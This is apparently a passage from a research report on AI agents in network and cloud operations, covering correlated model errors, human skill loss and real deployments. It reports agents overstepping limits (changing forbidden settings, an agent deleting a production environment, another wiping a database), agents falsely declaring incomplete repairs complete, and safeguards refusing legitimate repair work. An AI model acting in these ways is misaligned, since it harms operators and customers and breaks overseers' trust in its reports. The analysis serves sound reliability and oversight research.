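*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on real handovers in customer service at Alibaba. People who took over from an AI agent were more effective when the problem was technical or when a person had initiated the handover. They helped much less when the system called them only after the customer had become upset. Network controllers might have a similar problem if an agent hands over only after several mistaken repairs, because they would have to understand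 the agent's changes as well as the original fault.

The agent's own account of those changes might mislead them. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reports that AI-generated explanations in an energy-grid setting were well written but wrong. The researchers did not test whether grid operators would believe them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents gradually lose the skills that oversight requires, but most of their evidence comes from programming, writing and medicine.

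Even the methods for measuring skill loss in air traffic controllers are at an early stage. In *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone tried out some of these methods on five military controllers in a simulator.

### Practice, involvement and free time

Automation may give people time to think about the larger situation. The lower workload in Tao's experiment and the better awareness in one of Endsley and Kaber's conditions support this. But when the computer handled navigation in the 747 simulator, 20% of the pilots' reported thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves.

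Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings in the airspeed test (correlation 0.76). These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 pilots. They also do not show whether years of inattention weakened the pilots' skills or whether less able pilots find it harder to concentrate.

Refresher training is the simplest remedy for fading skill, and it seems to work for known procedures. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared practice, testing and mental rehearsal among 240 people who had learned a simulated process control task. In a similar experiment with 68 people, practising a plant's start-up procedure and demonstrating it in a test both helped participants retain it. *What should I do now?* reports promising results from short refreshers in the chemical industry,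 one in virtual reality for 24 trainee technicians and another for 45 people at work.

Training for unfamiliar faults is harder. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but these seven did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures. This fits Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies, and it suggests that a network company should vary the faults in its drills and not announce them beforehand.

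Keeping people involved in ordinary work may protect their skill and awareness. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the common assumption that a medium degree of automation is the best compromise, since people still do part of the job. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes one arrangement in which the AI gives specific advice that an operator can accept, reject or change. Endsley and Kaber's results suggest that controllers should also carry out some repairs themselves. A company would lose some of the agents' speed, but it could limit the loss by reserving only a small share of non-urgent faults for people.

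### From cockpits and clinics to networks

Network control depends heavily on the kind of thinking the pilots had most trouble with. A technician may remember for years how to close a breaker by hand, but finding which of several hundred routers is flooding a network requires following its changing state, comparing conflicting indications and deciding what to check next. The detailed aviation results therefore seem more relevant to diagnosis than the endoscopy results, which mainly concern visual attention.

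The participants in these studies had much more practice than a controller would get after AI agents took over most repairs. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. The Polish endoscopists still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. Skills could fade much further among network staff who worked without agents only once or twice a year.

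Network controllers often have more time and help than the pilots had. An aircraft close to a stall needs a response within seconds, while controllers in a long outage can call colleagues and the manufacturer. This should let them recover some of their awareness if their monitoring still works. During the 2022 Rogers outage it did not, and even a perfectly skilled controller would have struggled to work out the state of the network.

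People with similar training may also share weaknesses, so adding another controller may help less than expected. If the 16 pilots are typical, the three instrument faults would lead an average pilot into a deviation or near-stall 69% of the time. Two pilots working separately would both get into trouble about 53% of the time, compared with 47% if their errors were independent. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in separately written programs, although real pilots and controllers can reduce it by checking each other's work.

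Workers' experience matters too. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots mastered manual flying at the start of their careers, and the Polish endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Controllers who train alongside AI agents may never reach that level of manual skill. It is somewhat reassuring that using AI did not measurably harm the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists' later work without it, but they had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

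## Experiments: do different AI models make the same mistakes

A second AI agent adds less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Experiments suggest that buying the two agents from different suppliers helps, but much less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and programming tasks. None of the experiments measured β, the share of failures with a common cause, for agents that repair networks.

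### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of independence is the 27-program experiment mentioned earlier, reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification without discussing it with the others. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

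Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the versions averaged about 700 failures in a million tests. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more versions would have failed on the same test about 127 times if the failures had been independent. They actually did so 1,255 times, and eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

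Some pairs of versions failed on many of the same tests. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a version from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them. The Irvine version failed on 936 tests in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

Many of the shared mistakes concerned geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always at the program's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes, because they had corrected it after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone, the situation Eckhardt and Lee had modelled.

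Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of running several versions of a program and voting on their outputs, disputed the result along with some of his former students. They argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults, and that identical faults had been rare in their own work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that their critics had counted faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are different.

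Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument. A later experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics preferred, also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson showed that calculations that assume independence can overstate reliability. Some readers took their conclusion more broadly, but they did not claim that extra versions are useless. In the NASA experiment, a single version failed on an average of 0.6% of inputs, and a group of three failed on 0.02%.

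### The same specification, 40 years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification for a program. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, and asked each model for one version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

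Using a different agent system made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

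A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But of the 48 programs that passed the initial tests, 27 never failed, including every Codex program. Using one of those 27 would have been better than voting, but the initial tests could not identify them. The models may also have been trained on some of the same data, possibly including discussions of this well-known problem.

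### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It examined more than 350 language models, the kind of AI model on which most agents run, mainly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer.

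| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | Excess, as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% | 34% |

The often-quoted figure of 60% comes from the smaller set of models and needs a correction for chance. Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. If both models are wrong on 30 questions, chance alone would produce about 10 matching answers, leaving 20 that could match beyond chance. A rate of 60% means 18 matches, which is 8 of those 20, or 40%. Chance agreement is much lower on the Hugging Face questions, because most have ten options. The correction therefore lowers the HELM figure from 60% to 40% but the Hugging Face figure only from 42% to 34%, which narrows the gap between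 them from 18 percentage points to 6.

Even the corrected figures may overstate how much of the overlap in mistakes is specific to AI models. The baseline assumes that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely to be chosen, but a well-designed exam question often has one wrong answer that attracts people too.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face questions, the same increase in accuracy added about five points, a shared company added seven, and a shared base architecture added eight. Buying from a different supplier therefore removes one source of similarity,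 but two very accurate models may still share many mistakes.

Agreement on a wrong answer is especially dangerous when one agent checks another. When two agents make different wrong diagnoses, their disagreement can prompt a controller to investigate. *Scaling Sameness*, Gradient Institute's explainer on groups of similar AI agents, points out that a shared wrong diagnosis looks like confirmation.

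Kim and colleagues did not measure how often two models were wrong together in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that takes account of this as well. It compares all the answers of two models, both right and wrong, and corrects for their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

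The result is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 85 questions, only one is right on ten, and both are wrong on five. They choose the same wrong answer on four of those last five, so they agree on 89% of the questions. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.813, so the similarity is (0.89 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.41. Two models that were each right half the time would reach the same similarity with 61% agreement. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

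Unlike β, this similarity depends on which wrong answers the models choose. In the example, both models are wrong on 5% of questions, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a β of about 0.47. If they had chosen different wrong answers on all five of those questions, the similarity would fall to 0.20, but β would stay the same.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. In another experiment, nine models graded other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. An agent that checks repairs might likewise approve mistakes it would have made itself. Both experiments used models from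 early 2025 or before, so they don't show how similar the newest models are.

### When every model fails

A company with several agents also needs to know how often all of them will fail together. Comparing them two at a time is not enough to work this out, as the following example with three agents and four incidents shows.

| Incident | Agents that fail in case 1 | Agents that fail in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
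| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each agent fails on two incidents and each pair fails together on one. But all three fail together only in the second case, on one incident.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) counted how often 67 models from 21 suppliers all failed on the same mathematics problem. This happened on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.1%. These counts are small, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model.

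For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and asked the same questions again, all the models got the same ten wrong. With options to choose from, one of many models will often be right by luck. Diagnosing a network fault is usually an open-ended task, so multiple-choice tests probably understate the risk that no agent will find the cause.

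Voting does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

### Agents doing operational work

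In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents from five developers on 20 repair tasks in running business applications. Success rates ranged from 26% to 59%. The agents tended to fail in different ways. The two GPT-6 models often ran out of time, while Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.7 and several others more often changed settings that the task did not permit them to change. Fu and colleagues conclude that no single correction would help all ten.

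This is encouraging for a company that wants variety in its agents, but different mistakes can still leave the same service down. If one agent runs out of time and another changes the wrong setting, neither has repaired the service. Some habits were also common. In tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials and declared the work complete in 549 of them. A second agent with the same habit might accept an incomplete repair.

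Other studies found more similarity between suppliers. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), leading models from OpenAI and Google both failed mainly by leaving out a necessary action, and changing the software framework around a model hardly altered its pattern of failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared 22 combinations of model and surrounding software and found that related combinations shared more types of failure. Both studies compared types of mistake, which are easier to compare across tasks than joint failures.

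Even copies of one agent do not always fail together. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes 515 combinations of model and task in which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed under identical conditions. For these mistakes, β is less than 1, and a second attempt may succeed where the first failed.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the beta-factor model to three agents from different suppliers. The agents read official web pages and extracted hazard warnings for chemicals. On the harder pages, the best agent made no errors in 70 attempts, the second made seven in 69, and the weakest made 30 in 70. A majority vote was wrong once in 70. Voting therefore protected well against the weaker agents' errors but did no better than the best agent alone.

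Tunctürk and colleagues assumed values of β instead of measuring it. Raising β from 0 to 1 increased their upper estimate of the voting system's failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%. If the program that counted the votes failed 5% of the time, the estimate rose to 10.8% even with a β of 0. Shared errors mattered little here because their failure model caps the rate of shared errors at the best agent's failure rate, which was very low. With three equally good agents, β would matter much more.

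### Shared dependencies that benchmarks miss

Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) usually give each model accurate information and a working connection, so they miss many of the ways deployed agents could fail together.

| Shared dependency | Possible failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One model behind several products | Agents with different names have the same weaknesses | Near-identical errors in models from two companies |
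| Model updates | Many agents change their behaviour at once | Known from other software, but not measured for agents |
| Supplier or cloud service | Agents stop or become too slow | Interruptions during experiments |
| Tools, monitoring data and instructions | All agents act on the same false information | Simulation |
| Suppliers' safeguards | Agents refuse legitimate repair work | Occasional refusals in one experiment |
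| Text that an attacker can write | One message misleads every agent that reads it | Plausible, but not measured here |

Product names don't reliably show whether two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the AI company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A company that wants variety should ask its suppliers which model each product uses, and test the products as well.

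An update could make a rare mistake common overnight. A faulty model might make plausible but harmful repairs, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers at once. Users do not always control when they receive a new model. Tunctürk and colleagues, for instance, requested two of their models by names that did not specify a dated version. A network company could insist on fixed versions and roll out each change in stages.

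Supplier problems affected some of the experiments. Fu and colleagues attribute many of one model's unfinished repairs to its supplier, and three of the 90 requests that Tunctürk and colleagues sent to Google's model failed even after repeated attempts. These interruptions were minor, but a larger one could stop every agent that uses the affected supplier. Two suppliers may also rent computers from the same cloud company. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this concentration as a single point of failure, and says that European Union rules on technology suppliers to banks deal with only part of it.

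Relying on the same information may cause even more shared mistakes than using the same model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who decide by majority vote. When all three relied on the same false evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3% of the time. Using different models reduced this only to 96.8%, but giving the reviewers separate sources of evidence reduced it to 6.7%. The exact figures depend on how the researchers programmed the simulation, but the pattern is plausible. If the monitoring data wrongly shows that a router has failed, a different model may well restart it too. In 2014, one incorrect severity label misled both Intrado's staff and its automatic fallback.

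Fu and colleagues found that models sometimes refused a repair because their safeguards misclassified it as hacking. Retrying usually worked, but agents with the same safeguards might all refuse the same urgent repair during an outage.

Gradient Institute warns that a single malicious input could affect every agent in a group, but gives no measurements. An attacker might put misleading text in a customer's message or a log file that many agents read. Attackers can also test such text on publicly available models and keep what works on most of them. A β estimated from accidental faults would therefore probably be too low for deliberate attacks.

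Agents can also make each other's mistakes worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of simulated financial markets, points out that most earlier research tested models on isolated decisions. In a network, one agent's action changes the conditions the others face. For example, 50 agents might each move traffic to the same spare link, overload it, and then all try to move the traffic again.

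### People also err alike

Human controllers' mistakes are not independent either, particularly if they all learned from the same manual. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made similar mistakes at universities thousands of kilometres apart, and even the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The 27 human programs failed together on 1,255 of a million tests, compared with 429 for the 48 AI programs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the human programmers were students and the problem has been public for decades. Still, it shows that a group of AI agents can have strongly correlated failures and fail together less often than a group of people.

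*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices were substantially more alike than people's when neither group had any incentive to agree. The experiment used simple games, so it is only weak evidence about repairs.

Algorithmic monoculture is when many decisions depend on a single algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper about decisions such as hiring and lending, argues that it is less of a problem than critics suppose. One reason to accept a monoculture in network repair would be that one model is much better than the alternatives. For example, if two copies of a good agent each fail on 1% of incidents, with a β of 0.5, they will fail together on about 0.5% of incidents. Two different agents that each fail on 5% of incidents, with a β of only 0.1, will fail together on about 0.7%.

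This argument is weaker for a network with many sites, because a shared mistake can create more simultaneous repairs than the available crews can handle. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) shows mathematically, for financial firms, that adding agents does not remove the risk if they all use the same model.

Another option is to choose models that differ. Chen compared repeated answers from the best model with answers from a mixed group of similar quality. The mixed group's errors were less correlated (0.42 compared with 0.80), and combining three of its answers was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate. On hard questions, when Chen combined three models without matching their quality, their vote was on average ten points less accurate than the best of the three.

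A person and an AI model might be a better combination than two models. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that programs written by commercial AI models seemed to fail on different inputs from programs written by people. The researchers warn that large apparent gains can be misleading. When they paired a human-written program with one from a weak model, nearly all the pair's reliability came from the human program. If their main result also holds for incident response, it would be a reason to keep some human network controllers as checkers.

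### A test that could measure β

A company could estimate β by giving two agents copies of the same incidents and letting each work without seeing the other's answers. It would count how often each agent made a harmful repair, how often both did, and how often both made the same one. Counting suppliers can't replace this test. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) likewise recommends measuring how often agents reach the same wrong answer instead of assuming that different brands are independent.

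Suppose each agent makes a harmful repair in 50 of 1,000 incidents, and both do so in 20. Independence would predict 2.5 joint errors. The beta-factor model gives:

0.02 = 0.05β + (0.05(1 − β))²

Solving for β gives about 0.38. With only 20 joint errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. A test of 100 incidents with the same error rates would produce about two joint errors, which would be compatible with almost any value of β.

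Existing benchmarks could provide much of the material. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) contains 754 recorded incidents, which agents diagnose but do not repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers 90 problems on live systems, including metastable failures and failures with a common cause. Its software can also combine faults and components in more than 3,600 ways, enough for a larger test. But many of these combinations would be similar, and a company would have to weight them to match the incidents in its own network.

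Testing many different incidents gives more information than repeating a few many times. Tunctürk and colleagues made 267 successful requests but used only nine chemicals, so they had much less information than 267 separate cases would have given. Some repetition is useful because it shows how much two copies of the same agent differ by chance.

The test should also include failures of the shared dependencies. The company could supply false monitoring data, disconnect a supplier, install a new model version or insert a malicious message, and calculate a separate β for each. With more than two agents, it should count how often they all fail on the same incident. Human controllers should work on a sample of the same incidents, since a β of 0.4 for agents would be less worrying if the figure for people were 0.5.

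No test of this size could cover the rarest incidents. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. For such incidents, a company would have to assume a value of β. The cautious assumption is that agents using the same model will all fail together.

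## Observation: AI agents in working networks

By the end of 2026, telephone and cloud companies were using AI agents in live networks, mostly to watch equipment, diagnose faults and recommend repairs. Some agents could also make limited changes without a person's approval. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes letting agents decide and act without human intervention as still a longer-term ambition for the telecom industry.

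Working networks expose agents to problems that tests usually leave out, such as wrong access settings. But most of the evidence comes from companies that run or sell the agents, and they choose what to publish.

### Levels of network autonomy

TM Forum, a telecom industry association, grades network autonomy from level 0 to level 5. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* describes the industry's goal as "zero-touch, zero-wait, zero-trouble operations".

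| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | Provides monitoring tools | Run the network themselves |
| 1. Assisted | Carries out repetitive tasks that people set up in advance | Make the decisions and do the remaining work |
| 2. Partial | Detects and corrects certain problems in certain equipment | Supervise and handle everything else |
| 3. Conditional | Adjusts parts of the network to changing conditions, within limits that people set | Share the analysis and the decisions |
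| 4. High | Predicts problems and decides what to do across several parts of the network | Set goals and handle exceptions |
| 5. Full | Runs every service in all conditions | No routine work |

Network controllers' work changes most between levels 3 and 4, when they stop taking part in most individual decisions. A company can be at level 4 for one task and level 2 for another. It can also reach a high level with conventional automation, without AI agents.

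In a TM Forum survey of 80 telecom companies, 21% (about 17) placed themselves at level 3 or above, according to *Autonomous networks* by Nokia, which sells this kind of automation. The levels describe who does the work in normal conditions, but not who could take over in a failure. Two companies could both be at level 4 even if one had a practised team of controllers and the other had none.

### Two telephone companies

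Deutsche Telekom, a German telephone company, began using an agent called RAN Guardian in November 2025. It works on the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to antennas. In its first month, the agent started more than 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets, according to Geelen's *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, a company announcement from early 2026.

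RAN Guardian consists of several smaller agents. Geelen explains in an earlier announcement that one searches event listings and social media for large public events and estimates their size. Another checks whether the nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, and monitors them during the event. A third moves capacity or changes settings where necessary, and records the result. AT&T's controllers did similar work when they prepared for Mother's Day.

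During Carnival in February 2026, the agent found about 130 events that would each draw more than 10,000 people. It checked the 611 mobile sites that served them and adjusted the five that reached peak load. Geelen reports that the time needed to manage a major event fell from hours to about a minute. The earlier announcement gave a smaller improvement, from about an hour to a few minutes. Neither source explains how the company measured the improvement.

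These results concern predictable peaks in traffic, and a wrong setting at one site would probably affect only the people near it. A planned system called MINDR would extend the agents' work to the core network, where one mistake can affect a whole country, as happened at Rogers in 2022. Deutsche Telekom planned the first releases for later in 2026. In October, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reported that the company was keeping human approval for critical changes.

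Elisa, a Finnish telephone company, has a much longer record of automation. TelcoTitans reports that over fifteen years, Elisa's network incidents fell by 83% while data traffic grew more than twentyfold and spending stayed flat. Most of that period came before today's AI agents, so the figure mainly describes conventional automation, although the headline of Tomás (2026), *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*, makes the improvement sound like a result of AI.

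Nokia's *The game changer* reports that Elisa had 73% fewer incidents affecting customers a decade after it opened an automated operations centre. The two figures may not count the same incidents from the same starting year. If they do, incidents fell by about 12% a year in the first ten years and 9% a year in the next five, which would give no sign that agents have sped up the improvement.

A count of incidents is also weak evidence about rare shared failures. A network in which such a failure occurs once every 19 years on average has a 45% chance of going 15 years without one. Nokia adds that Elisa's system predicts and prevents 96% of all incidents, which is hard to check because nobody can observe an incident that did not happen.

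Elisa's spending suggests that it needs far fewer people per unit of traffic than it once did. The spending doesn't show whether the company dismissed controllers, gave them other work or hired fewer new ones.

Elisa is building agents for diagnosis and repair with Google's Gemini models and Vertex AI platform, according to TelecomTV's *Elisa and Google Cloud expand collaboration to deliver AI-driven autonomous networks*. Deutsche Telekom is using the same models and platform for MINDR. Two networks in different countries will therefore depend on one supplier, much as several American telephone companies depended on DSC's software in 1991. A faulty model update could reach both, although their agents will have different instructions, tools and authority.

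### Cloud operations and power grids

Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, sends users' requests to AI models from several developers. The team that runs this service uses an agent to investigate alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, when one model's responses were stopping partway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a recommended next step and a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem. The on-call engineer read the post and decided what to do.

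This is one example from the team that uses the agent, so it is weak evidence of how often the diagnoses are right. Somarouthu also reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and that the team can put controls on the rest. That makes the agent much safer than one with full authority, but the share of read-only calls is a poor measure of risk, because about 31 of every 1,000 calls might change something and a single bad change can delete a database.

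The agent runs on Kiro, so it may depend on the service whose failures it investigates. It could still help if one model had trouble and others worked. If the whole service failed, the team would also lose the agent, unless they had another way to run it. AWS's engineers had a similar problem in October 2025, when some of their repair tools depended on the database that had failed.

There is much less public information about AI agents in power grids. Automatic equipment has long disconnected lines and customers within seconds, as it did in Spain and Portugal in 2025, but it follows fixed rules. Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts such a shutdown by 2028. Its main example is a hypothetical AI model that misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions.

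Gartner, a research and consulting company, published no method or probability for this forecast, so it is an opinion and not evidence of how often such failures occur. Its example is plausible, because disconnecting customers at the wrong time probably made the Iberian blackout worse. Gartner recommends an override that only authorised people can use. This would help during a long restoration, but a grid can collapse too quickly for anyone to use the override, as the Iberian grid did.

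The table compares the deployments.

| Where | Agents' work | What they can change alone | What happened to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | Preparing mobile sites for large events | Capacity and settings | Kept, with approval of critical changes |
| Elisa | Diagnosis and repair, still in development | Not clear | Fewer per unit of traffic; no staff numbers |
| Amazon's Kiro team | Investigating alarms | Very little | Kept, but moved from investigating to deciding |
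| Power grids | Little public information | Not known | Not known |

None of these companies is known to have removed all its human controllers, so their results cannot show how agents would perform alone.

### Agents as first responders

Some engineers want agents to have much more authority. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has started a company based on it. Tane thinks agents can already do most on-call work. Under his proposal, they would respond to every alarm first, fix what they could, and call a person only for something they could not work out. He expects most teams won't do this.

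The proposal would spare people much tedious work at night, but current test results suggest they would still receive many calls. The best agent that Fu and colleagues tested completed 59% of its repair tasks. At that rate, a team with 1,000 incidents a year would still handle 410, and these would probably be harder than average. Its engineers would also have had less recent practice on easier incidents.

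A more serious problem is that an agent may not detect when it needs to call somebody. In the same tests, agents often did only part of a repair and declared the work complete. Under Tane's arrangement, nobody would hear about such a fault until another alarm went off or a customer complained.

Hochstein compares putting agents on call to adding an automatic control system, since operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy. He also considers agents the most complex software ever built. The comparison is useful because earlier control systems caused problems. AT&T's recovery routine prolonged its 1990 failure, and automatic health checks at AWS removed working equipment in 2025.

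### Services that agents interrupted

The best-documented interruption, at AWS in mid-December 2025, lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes to a system, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention.

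Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI, because someone had misconfigured an access role. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, it also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

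The two accounts mostly agree on what happened, and Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. The wrong access setting explains why the tool could do this, but not why it chose such a drastic repair. As Amazon argues, an engineer with the same access could have made the same mistake. To show that the tool was no riskier than an engineer, Amazon would need to publish how many interruptions each causes per change. It has since required peer review for access to live systems, so it evidently saw some value in having a second person check.

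Amazon employees told the Financial Times that this was the second recent disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second disruption had happened in another part of Amazon.

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). No supervisor could have noticed the mistake and stopped it in that time. Requiring approval for deletions might have prevented the loss, as might a backup that the agent could not reach.

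*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. This shows that such accidents are no longer isolated, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks that agents completed safely. Cyera sells products that protect companies from this kind of damage.

None of these reports shows several agents making the same harmful mistake at once. The AWS and Cursor cases each involved one agent, and Cyera's total does not show whether any of its cases were connected. This is only slightly reassuring, because most agents in live networks still have narrow authority, and a company that has an accident may not know that another company's agent failed in the same way.

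A supplier's failure can stop many agents at once, even if none of them makes a mistake. On November 13, 2026, Anthropic reported errors in its chatbot, its coding agent Claude Code, and the service through which other companies use its models. Agents that relied on those models probably had trouble at the same time, but there is no record of how many stopped or what work they left undone.

Aviation offers better evidence of automatic systems failing together. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a study by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Failures spread through connections between automatic systems. Some systems designed as backups had hidden links that made them fail as if they were a single system. One system could also hide another's fault by compensating for it, until the aircraft was in a state that was hard for the crew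 to recover from.

These were conventional aircraft systems, and the study looked only at flights that had gone wrong. Its findings are still relevant to a network with separate agents for monitoring, diagnosis and repair, because the agents would affect each other through the equipment they share. In the aviation cases, pilots were central to recovery because they changed which automatic systems were in control. Network controllers could do the same only if they knew what each agent was doing.

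### Nine outages in six days

Several well-known services failed between November 12 and 17, 2026, which led some officials to suspect a common cause. Hochstein collected news reports and the organisations' own statements about nine of the failures. None of these accounts blamed a cyberattack.

| Service | Start | Stated cause | Security patch involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | November 12 | Two software bugs | Not established |
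| US air traffic | November 13 | New router; details in dispute | No sign of it |
| Workday | November 13 | Backup site wrote to live databases | No sign of it |
| Anthropic | November 13 | None published | Not known |
| United Airlines | November 16 | None published | Not known |
| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | Software bug in the bank's own systems | Not established |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 17 | Patch for flaws in the programming language PHP | Yes |
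| Apple | November 17 | Internal update | Not established |
| Marriott | November 17 | None published | Not known |

The proposed common cause is a rush to install security patches. AI models had found thousands of software flaws in the preceding months, and attackers might exploit any left unpatched. Companies therefore had more patches to install and less time to test each one. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said officials had looked closely at the outages and believed they occurred because companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Senator Mark Warner made a similar argument. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also reported that some patches for flaws found by AI had caused system failures.

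This would be an unusual common cause. The organisations would share only a pressure that made each of them more likely to make its own mistake in the same period, whereas the telephone companies in 1991 shared a faulty program.

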